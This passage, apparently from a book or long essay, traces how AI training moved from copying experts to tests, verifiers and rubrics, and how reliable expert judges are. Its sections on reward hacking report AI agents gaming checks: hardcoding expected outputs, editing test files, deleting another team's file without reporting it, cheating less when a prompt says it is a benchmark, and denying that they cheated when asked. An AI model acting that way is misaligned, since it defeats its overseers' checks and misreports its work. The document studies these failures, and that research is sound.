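Developers usually train against bad behaviour, but a reward-seeking model gets full marks whenever it correctly predicts what the grader will reward, which leaves training nothing to correct. The model may instead learn more about what graders check. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for this from 2025, in which training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. They also discuss inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it no longer means disobeying them. This helps in part but can still leave unwanted behaviour in other settings. They propose testing for reward-seeking at intervals during training, which could show developers when the tendency is growing but would not remove it.

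## Replacing the expert's judgment with tests and rubrics

In a board game, the rules determine who has won, so no player can win by impressing a judge. A computer can easily apply the rules to millions of games. Games therefore gave researchers an early way to compare learning from experts with learning from results.

### Backgammon with and without expert games

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) compared two neural networks for playing backgammon. One of them, Neurogammon, learned from a database of recorded expert games, with the experts' moves as the correct answers. It also used features Tesauro had designed by hand to represent experts' concepts. Neurogammon won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad, but by human standards it was only a strong intermediate player.

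TD-Gammon started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. The network estimates the likely result from each position, and training moves each estimate towards the one that follows it. In simplified form:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (next estimate − old estimate)

Suppose the network gives White a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a 60 per cent chance after the next move. With a step size of 0.1, training raises the first estimate to 51 per cent. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so over many games the results come to influence the estimates for earlier positions.

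After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon. Self-play had made up for the lack of both expert games and expert features, but had not yet done better than them. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, TD-Gammon overtook every earlier program. Its results against some of the world's best players were:

| Version | Games | Net points lost | Average loss per game |
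|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

The best earlier commercial program lost about 0.66 points per game on the same scale. The matches were short for a game with so much luck, and the later versions also looked further ahead, so the table does not measure the effect of self-play alone.

TD-Gammon also played some opening moves differently from the experts. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed to try to quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon instead moved one of its rearmost pieces. A few top players tried this and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play. A program that copied expert games from the 1980s would have learned to slot.

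Backgammon suits self-play unusually well. The dice lead the program into varied positions, and even players who move at random eventually finish a game. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, by Pollack and Blair, produced a competitive player with a much cruder method, simple hill-climbing, which suggests that the success of self-play in backgammon is partly due to the game itself. Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself. Such a program would need another source of randomness.

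### Go without human games

Go has no dice. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, left out the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and repeated this cycle:

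1. In each position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays the game to the end, with some random variation in its moves, and the rules decide the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search preferred and to predict the winner more accurately.

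After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. That score exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.

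For a fairer comparison, they also trained a network of the same design on human games. It chose the human player's move 60.4 per cent of the time and predicted expert moves better than the self-taught network did. But within 24 hours of starting to train, the self-taught player was beating it.

AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by learning from human games and used hand-made features. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues had suggested that even reliable expert data might limit performance, citing a 1984 handbook on building expert systems.

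AlphaGo Zero still needed its developers to give it the rules of Go, a way to score finished games, and the fact that rotating the board doesn't change a position's value. This knowledge was complete and easy to write down, so the program could simulate any game perfectly, but few experts outside games work under rules like these.

### Verifiable rewards for language models

Most requests to a chatbot don't end in a win or a loss as a game does, but a program can check the answers to some of them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts tasks with checkable answers and earns a reward when a verifier accepts its answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several kinds of verifier, including programs that compare an answer with a known one, programs that check proofs, and unit tests, which run code and check its output.

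The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method widely known in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*. Its procedure for mathematics and programming was:

1. People collect problems with reference answers or tests.
2. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, with its reasoning before its answer.
3. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second reward, with equal weight, depends on setting out the answer in the required format.
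4. The program compares each attempt with the rest of its group.
5. Training makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the cycle repeats.

The comparison in step 4 uses a version of the advantage, the measure that MacGlashan and colleagues had proposed for human trainers:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Someone therefore has to choose problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

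DeepSeek first applied this to a model whose only examples of reasoning were those in its original training text. On a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, the share of problems it solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its reasoning became longer, and it began to recheck its steps. DeepSeek did not use a reward model for these problems because the model being trained might learn to exploit it.

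The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is imperfect, because DeepSeek's model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which would have included many worked solutions. The trained model's output mixed languages and was hard to read. To make the version it released, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of readable examples, and later used reward models based on human preferences to score responses to general requests.

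Checking only the final answer can also give full reward to a model that reaches the right number through a bad argument, and it doesn't work for the many mathematical problems that ask for a proof and have no final number. To address this, DeepSeek's later system, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), used mathematicians again. They scored proofs as sound, slightly flawed or wrong, and DeepSeek trained a verifier model to predict the scores and describe any faults. Another model checked that the faults were real, because the verifier could otherwise be rewarded for predicting the right score while inventing faults. DeepSeek then used the verifier's scores as the reward for writing proofs. The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

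Experts therefore still choose problems, write tests, supply reference answers and sometimes mark work. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that verifiable rewards are useful only where there is a correct answer to check against. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training can withstand some wrong rewards. This makes sense if the errors are random. If a verifier marks 10 per cent of answers wrongly, correct answers still receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. But if it always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, training will teach the model to give answers of that kind.

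### Rubrics that specialists write

No program can compare a doctor's advice with a single correct answer. A specialist can, however, list what a good reply should contain, and a language model can then check each item. Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this approach in *HealthBench*, a test of how well models handle conversations about health. A group of 262 doctors wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and the score for a reply is:

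score = points for all the criteria the reply meets ÷ the highest total it could have earned

Suppose someone describes sudden chest pain. A rubric might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 8 for suggesting that they wait until morning. A reply that asks about symptoms and recommends an ambulance scores 15 out of 15. One that recommends an ambulance but adds that waiting until morning would also be fine scores 2 out of 15, or 13 per cent.

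The doctors could not mark every reply from every new model, so OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked them instead. To check its marking, the researchers compared its decisions with doctors' decisions on 34 criteria that several doctors had agreed were important. The conversations fell into seven themes, such as emergencies and uncertainty. In five of the seven, GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors more closely than the average doctor agreed with the others. This is good evidence that a model can apply such criteria about as consistently as a doctor. It is weaker evidence about the thousands of criteria written for single conversations, and it doesn't show whether the criteria were right.

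Developers also use rubrics as rewards. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a small language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the results, with separate weights for hard rules and general principles. The total replaces the 1 or 0 from a verifier, and the rest of the training is much the same. This extends reinforcement learning to essays, advice and other work without a single right answer, but the model being trained can now raise its score more by satisfying the grading model than by improving its work.

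*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested for this by using one model to supply the rewards and a panel of three stronger models to judge the results. The judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they judged the replies without it. The two verdicts differed even with stronger judges, so the rubrics themselves were partly at fault. All the judges were language models, and human specialists might have decided differently.

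*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one way a model can raise its rubric score without improving its answer. If the criteria reward signs of careful reasoning, such as rechecking a result, the model can add more checks. A single total score also gives every step of a long solution the same reward, including the wrong steps.

### The market for professionals' criteria

Writing criteria for thousands of tasks takes many specialists, and companies such as Mercor now recruit them for AI developers. Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying more than 30,000 people a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. The same month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models. OpenAI had not looked for such professional knowledge in InstructGPT's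 labellers.

Developers are also trying to avoid this expense. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* reports that no public collection of rubrics for reasoning problems was large enough for training, so its researchers had GPT-5 write rubrics for 16,000 problems. GPT-5 attempted each problem several times, and a program sorted the attempts by comparing their answers with the known answer. GPT-5 then compared the successful attempts with the failures and listed what made the difference. This works only because somebody had already supplied the right answers. For a legal opinion or a treatment plan, there may be no such answer, and a specialist then has to sort the good attempts from the bad.

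### Passing the test without doing the task

If a test gives a sorting program the numbers 3, 1 and 2 and expects 1, 2 and 3, a model could pass by writing a program that always prints 1, 2 and 3. This is reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. If it happens in training, the verifier gives the false solution full marks and training makes similar ones more likely. LEAP's proofs would have ruled out this trick because they covered every possible input, though they had other gaps.

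*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave AI agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. Keeping some tests hidden, an obvious way to catch the first trick, improved detection very little. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases, so the more useful safeguard was the kind of judge that tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

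Better-protected tests can reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with several steps and tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that measured success. Simple protections reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of attempts, without making the models less successful at the tasks. But models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks may mean only that the models could solve them without cheating.

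The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for many models in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. The rates for some of the 20 models were:

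| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, but its margin of error ran from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be due to chance, and suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

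A low rate could also mean that a model recognises tests. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a different environment, designed to tempt it to take a shortcut. It did so in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that this was a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The author spent a few days on this work and calls it very tentative, and it covers only one environment, but it fits the evidence that some models adapt to what they expect a grader to reward.

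Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

Cheating can also spread when agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before any had seen a teammate's work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Some of the first-round agents may have taken the instruction as permission, but that doesn't explain the increase. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected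 the cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. Deleting rejected work from the shared record might prevent more cheating than labelling it.

### How far learning without experts can go

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the approach can extend well beyond games and mathematics. They say that developers have used up most of the best human data, and that this data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. They want agents to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more with the help of a proof checker.

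They particularly object to having people judge an action before seeing its consequences, because the agent then cannot discover a strategy that its judges underrate. The history of backgammon supports this objection. An expert grading opening moves in 1990 would probably have marked TD-Gammon's better move as a mistake.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. We would expect such a gap if progress depends heavily on having a reliable way to check results. The gap suggests that developers have not yet found good enough rewards for open-ended work, but it does not refute Silver and Sutton, whose proposal is meant to supply better ones.

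Measurements from the real world are also easy to satisfy in the wrong way. An agent whose reward is a lower resting heart rate could recommend exercise or a drug the person doesn't need. Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide which measurements count, for example by saying how satisfied they are. That would correct some mistakes, but it would make the reward depend on users' approval again, and the withdrawn GPT-4o update shows the risk of that.

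The number of attempts a program needs may be an even greater difficulty. Tesauro observed in 1995 that a game program can generate almost unlimited experience, while a program for financial trading may have only a fixed amount of past data. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold later succeeded at this, but it relied on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in its longer run, and its losses harmed no one. A program that learned to treat patients by trial and error would need a simulator of the human body accurate enough to replace real patients, and nobody has one.

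## How reliable experts were assumed to be

Where a program cannot learn by trial and error, as in medicine, it has to learn from people, and its designers have to decide how far to trust them. A driver who is supposed to stay in the middle of the lane can illustrate four possible assumptions:

- *Correct.* The driver always steers to the right place, so the program should copy every action.
- *Correct but noisy.* The driver aims for the middle and misses slightly, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. The program should ignore the scatter and learn the aim.
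- *Consistently biased.* The driver always runs too close to the kerb. The program needs some other source of information to recognise this as a mistake.
- *Less able than the learner.* The driver is a novice supervising a car that already drives better. The program should learn what the novice wants without copying how they would do it.

| Method | Assumption about the expert | What it does about error |
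|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Correct | The engineer reruns old cases, which exposes contradictions but not mistakes the expert always makes |
| LEAP | Possibly wrong at any step | Stores only steps it can prove correct |
| CAP | Correct by definition | Nothing, since the user's choice is the standard |
| Behavioural cloning | Correct, or correct but noisy | Smooths out scattered slips and copies consistent ones |
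| DAgger | Correct even in the learner's situations | Corrects the learner's errors and copies the expert's |
| Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning | Trying to score well, not always succeeding | Matches the expert's performance, errors included |
| Noisy-rational inverse reinforcement learning | Correct but noisy | Treats worse choices as chance |
| Reward models and RLHF | Correct but noisy | Pools many comparisons, usually from many people |
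| Verifiers | The test's author is correct | Applies the test exactly, including any mistake in it |
| Rubrics | Correct about what matters | Applies the criteria to every answer, including any wrong ones |
| Weak-to-strong training | Less able than the learner | Relies on the learner's own knowledge to resist wrong labels |

None of these methods assumes that the expert is consistently biased. LEAP could catch a repeated mistake because it had a theory to check the expert's work against, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that biases can't be separated from goals by watching behaviour alone. Noise is much easier to deal with, and psychologists had shown how to remove some of it before most of these methods existed.

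### Models that predicted better than the judges they copied

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a simple formula that imitates a professional could be more accurate than the professional. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected personality test results from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had 11 scores and a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl gave the scores to 29 clinical psychologists, who rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

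For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He built these models without using the diagnoses. He then correlated the psychologists' ratings and the models' predictions with the diagnoses. A correlation is 0 when predictions are useless and 1 when they are perfect. The average was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their models, and the model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

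His explanation was that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or bored may rate the same scores differently on two occasions, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. However, a weighted sum also loses any skill that depends on unusual combinations of scores. An equation from earlier research shows how the gain and the loss balance:

judge's accuracy = *G* × *E* × *S* + *C* × √(1 − *E*²) × √(1 − *S*²)

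model's accuracy = *G* × *E*

*G* measures how closely the judge's model agrees with the best weighted sum, and *E* measures how well that sum predicts the diagnoses. *S* measures how well the model predicts the judge's own ratings. *C* measures whether the judge's departures from the model contain any useful information.

The averages for the 29 psychologists were 0.68 for *G*, 0.46 for *E*, 0.77 for *S* and 0.08 for *C*. With these values, the first part of the judge's accuracy is about 0.24 and the second about 0.05. The model is perfectly consistent, which raises the first part to 0.31, but it has no second part. It is still slightly more accurate than the psychologists because their departures from their own formulas were mostly unhelpful.

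Those departures were not all random. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later analysis of Meehl's data, found that models that accounted for the spread of a patient's scores fitted the psychologists' ratings better than a weighted sum did. Some of the apparent inconsistency was therefore a pattern too complicated for Goldberg's models to capture. But *C* shows that the departures added little accuracy, whatever caused them.

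Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The averaged rating had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. A model of the averaged rating was slightly less accurate, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But averaging required 29 people to rate every patient, whereas a model that has learned from a psychologist's ratings can then replace that psychologist.

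### Random weights

Goldberg believed that a model extracts a judge's sound policy from their erratic behaviour. If so, the weights it learns should be better than weights chosen at random. Robyn Dawes tested this with Bernard Corrigan and reviewed the results in 1979. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared five sets of predictions. For the random models, the researchers put all the measurements on a common scale and decided only whether each should count for or against the outcome. They drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each task. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome:

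| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Staff ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

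The models beat the judges in every row, but random weights did about as well as the models overall, and equal weights did better than both. The judges' particular weights therefore contributed little. The useful knowledge was which measurements to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and the random models included this too.

Dawes concluded that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors described biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did. Similarly, in HealthBench, doctors write the criteria and a formula adds up the points.

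Dawes knew of one published exception. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 per cent of the time, and models of their judgments were right 72 per cent of the time. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios, which had very uneven distributions, 72 per cent of the models did better than the officers they were based on. Predictions from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were more accurate than either, at 80 per cent correct.

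In all these tasks, experts received a short list of measurements and gave a number or a category. The results provide little evidence about an expert who notices something not on the list. The cases were also separate, so a wrong prediction about one patient did not change the next patient's scores.

### The clean-up effect

A behavioural clone models a person's actions in the same way that a model of a judge models judgments. When the clone performs more consistently than the person it copied, researchers call this the clean-up effect. Bratko reports that researchers had seen the effect in every physical task they had cloned, including pole balancing and flying, but only occasionally in each.

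The cause is probably much the same as in Goldberg's study. Suppose a pilot faces nearly the same situation ten times, pulls the stick back eight times and pushes it forward twice by mistake. A decision tree that gives the most common action will always pull back. A clone that reproduces the pilot's probabilities will make the mistake one time in five. A very detailed tree may also learn to repeat the two mistakes, because it finds an irrelevant difference that seems to explain them. Cutting back the trees, as Sammut and colleagues did for their autopilots, helps to prevent them from learning such mistakes.

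A clone has a further difficulty that Goldberg's models did not. Removing a pilot's random slips also removes some of the recoveries that follow them, and recordings of good pilots contain few recoveries to begin with. This may be one reason the effect was common in diagnosis but only occasional in physical tasks.

In *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023) tried to improve the flight recordings before training neural networks to copy them. They asked 25 amateurs, some of whom had never used a flight simulator, to fly three manoeuvres. One was the Immelmann, in which the aircraft flies half a loop upwards and then rolls level. The researchers wrote formulas to score each attempt, for example by how far the half-loop strayed from a semicircle, and trained networks with and without the worst attempts in the data.

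For the Immelmann, dropping the worst quarter of the 162 attempts gave the best results. Dropping 40 per cent made the clone worse, probably because too few examples remained. For another manoeuvre, the split-S, the best clone flew four of its five test runs as well as the top quarter of the volunteers' attempts. Five runs are too few for a precise comparison, and the volunteers were amateurs. The improvement came from the scoring formulas as well as from averaging. The formulas gave the researchers an independent standard, so they could remove bad flying even if most of the volunteers had the same fault.

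Without a standard for checking an expert's answers, a program has to assume what the errors are like. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the usual training method treats an imperfect recording as ideal, which teaches a robot to imitate mistakes. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) describes earlier work that corrects for errors when their rate is known. If a labeller approves of 68 per cent of a robot's actions but presses the wrong key 20 per cent of the time, the true share of good actions is (0.68 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.20), or 80 per cent. The error rate is difficult to find because measuring it normally requires some correct answers for comparison.

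In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), a program clones an imperfect demonstrator, then adds noise to make versions of the clone that act at random more and more often. It assumes that the noisier versions perform worse, so nobody has to rank them. From this ranking it learns a reward function and looks for a policy that scores higher than the demonstrator. This can work if the demonstrator is roughly competent. But if a driver always hugs the kerb, added noise may make the clone hug it less, and the learned reward may then favour hugging it even more.

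### Why averaging removes noise but not bias

Suppose five judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are right:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.94

If five judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. This figure is the sum of the chances that all five, exactly four and exactly three judges are right. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as one judge.

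Real judges usually fall between these extremes. Suppose that all the judges get the same 10 per cent of cases wrong, and that their other mistakes are independent. If each judge is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, the majority of five is right about 89 per cent of the time. Adding more judges cannot raise this above 90 per cent.

A theoretical result from 2026 draws a similar line between random and repeated errors. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), the learner asks an expert about the situations it reaches, as in DAgger, but chance corrupts some of the answers. Let *η* be the share of answers that are corrupt, and let *ρ* be the largest share of those that any single action can receive. The guarantee requires:

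*η* × (1 + *ρ*) < 1

This ensures that the correct action is the most common answer. If the errors scatter evenly over ten wrong actions, *ρ* is 0.1, and an expert who is wrong 70 per cent of the time still gives the correct action in 30 per cent of answers and each wrong one in 7 per cent. If the expert always makes the same mistake, *ρ* is 1, and the guarantee holds only if the expert is right more than half the time.

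Close agreement between experts can make a shared error harder to notice. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about which information matters, a model of them will reproduce it. Backgammon experts agreed for decades on slotting, so a vote among them would have confirmed the mistake that TD-Gammon exposed.

### Separate models or a pooled one

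In 1992, Sammut and colleagues built a separate autopilot for each of their three pilots because the pilots flew differently. Mixing the recordings could have combined parts of techniques that worked only as a whole. Averaging relies on people trying to do the same thing with different amounts of error, and it can fail badly when they use different techniques that each work. For example, if half of a group of drivers pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, the average steering angle takes the car straight into the branch.

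Freitas and colleagues, one of whom had worked with Michie on cloning pilots in the 1990s, instead pooled recordings from their 25 volunteers to avoid the bias that might come from using only one or two people. Pooling was safer in their experiment because each manoeuvre had a prescribed shape and everyone flew at full throttle, which left less room for different techniques.

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe RLHF reward models as learning from the combined choices of many crowdworkers, and they see a conflict between this practice and the idea of a single reward function. Reinforcement learning developed around tasks with a clear measure of success, such as using as little energy as possible, whereas preferences differ between people and change over time.

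Labellers disagree quite often. Ouyang and colleagues found that two InstructGPT labellers comparing the same pair of answers agreed about 73 per cent of the time, and that agreement was 77 per cent among a second group, who had produced no training data. In earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported only about 63 per cent agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, compared with the 50 per cent expected if both chose at random.

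These agreement rates imply how often labellers would be right if every comparison had a right answer. Two people who are each right with probability *p* and make independent mistakes agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². An agreement rate of 73 per cent then implies that each is right about 84 per cent of the time, and 63 per cent implies about 75 per cent. A majority of three people who are each right 84 per cent of the time would be right about 93 per cent of the time.

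But the calculation is misleading if people disagree because they want different things. Suppose labellers choose the shorter of two answers in 70 per cent of comparisons. Everyone may mildly prefer short answers, or 70 per cent of people may always want them and the other 30 per cent never. In either case, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the shorter answer a score about 0.85 points higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards short answers for everyone. That suits people with a mild preference, but in a divided group it gives 30 per cent of users the wrong length every time.

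Developers could distinguish these cases by recording who made each choice and collecting enough choices from each person, but this is expensive. Pooling choices from many people also has advantages. One person may supply too few comparisons to train a useful model, and their quirks would affect every user, including the millions who never labelled anything. Pooling is easiest to justify on questions of fact, where independent mistakes cancel out. It is much harder to justify on questions of style or values, where the result is a compromise that may suit few people well.

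### Experts who are weaker than the learner

Pooling does not help much if the whole group knows less than the machine. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They could not yet test people supervising a machine more capable than themselves, so they used a small language model as the supervisor and a larger one as the learner:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy on new questions.
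2. The small model labelled a fresh set of questions, with some mistakes.
3. They trained the large model on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the learner recovers:

gap recovered = (learner's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct answers − supervisor's accuracy)

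If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the learner trained on its answers scores 72, and a copy of the learner trained on correct answers scores 80, the learner has recovered 60 per cent of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A learner that copied all the supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

Large models usually did better than their supervisors. They had already learned a great deal from their training text, so they needed the labels mainly to learn which task to do. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap. This required a change to the training method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it was confident. The change helps when the learner is right and the supervisor is wrong, but it could also strengthen the learner's mistakes.

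The results were much worse for reward models, where the learner had to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer and typically recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. This is discouraging for RLHF, because developers need weaker supervisors to help judge answers. Burns and colleagues also warned that a person's mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may easily predict human errors and learn to reproduce them.

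In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that learners gained more from a supervisor whose knowledge complemented their own. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, so a developer who replaces human labellers with several advanced models may get less independent advice than the number of models suggests.

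In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. Human researchers had spent a week on the most promising existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between two small models. The agents recovered 97 per cent. But their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic used it to train Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. The agents could also test many ideas against a score based on correct answers, and no such score would exist if the supervisor were the best judge available.

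### Errors in the experts' answer keys

Developers also need experts to write tests that advanced models cannot already pass. If the expert's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in 2025, has 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that published research directly contradicted about 29 per cent of the official answers. The exam's organisers commissioned their own review and put the figure for these subjects at about 18 per cent.

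One of the disputed questions asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, so it has never existed as a gas in any ordinary sense, and chemists expect it to be a reactive solid. The person who wrote the question may have known the field well but cared more about finding a difficult answer than a sound one.

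The organisers probably increased the error rate by keeping only questions that leading models answered wrongly, because a model that gives the true answer to a question with a faulty key is also marked wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have faulty keys. If the models correctly answer 80 per cent of the other 950, only 190 of those remain. If all 50 faulty questions survive, the share with errors rises from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent. Reviewers could have removed the faulty questions, but according to FutureHouse they did not have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

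*HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined the whole exam with specialists and language models. Only about a quarter of the questions passed without changes. The reviewers revised nearly half and marked the rest, more than a quarter, as uncertain. Leading models scored roughly 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, so the examiners' mistakes had lowered their original scores. The reviewers needed the models' help to find some of these mistakes.

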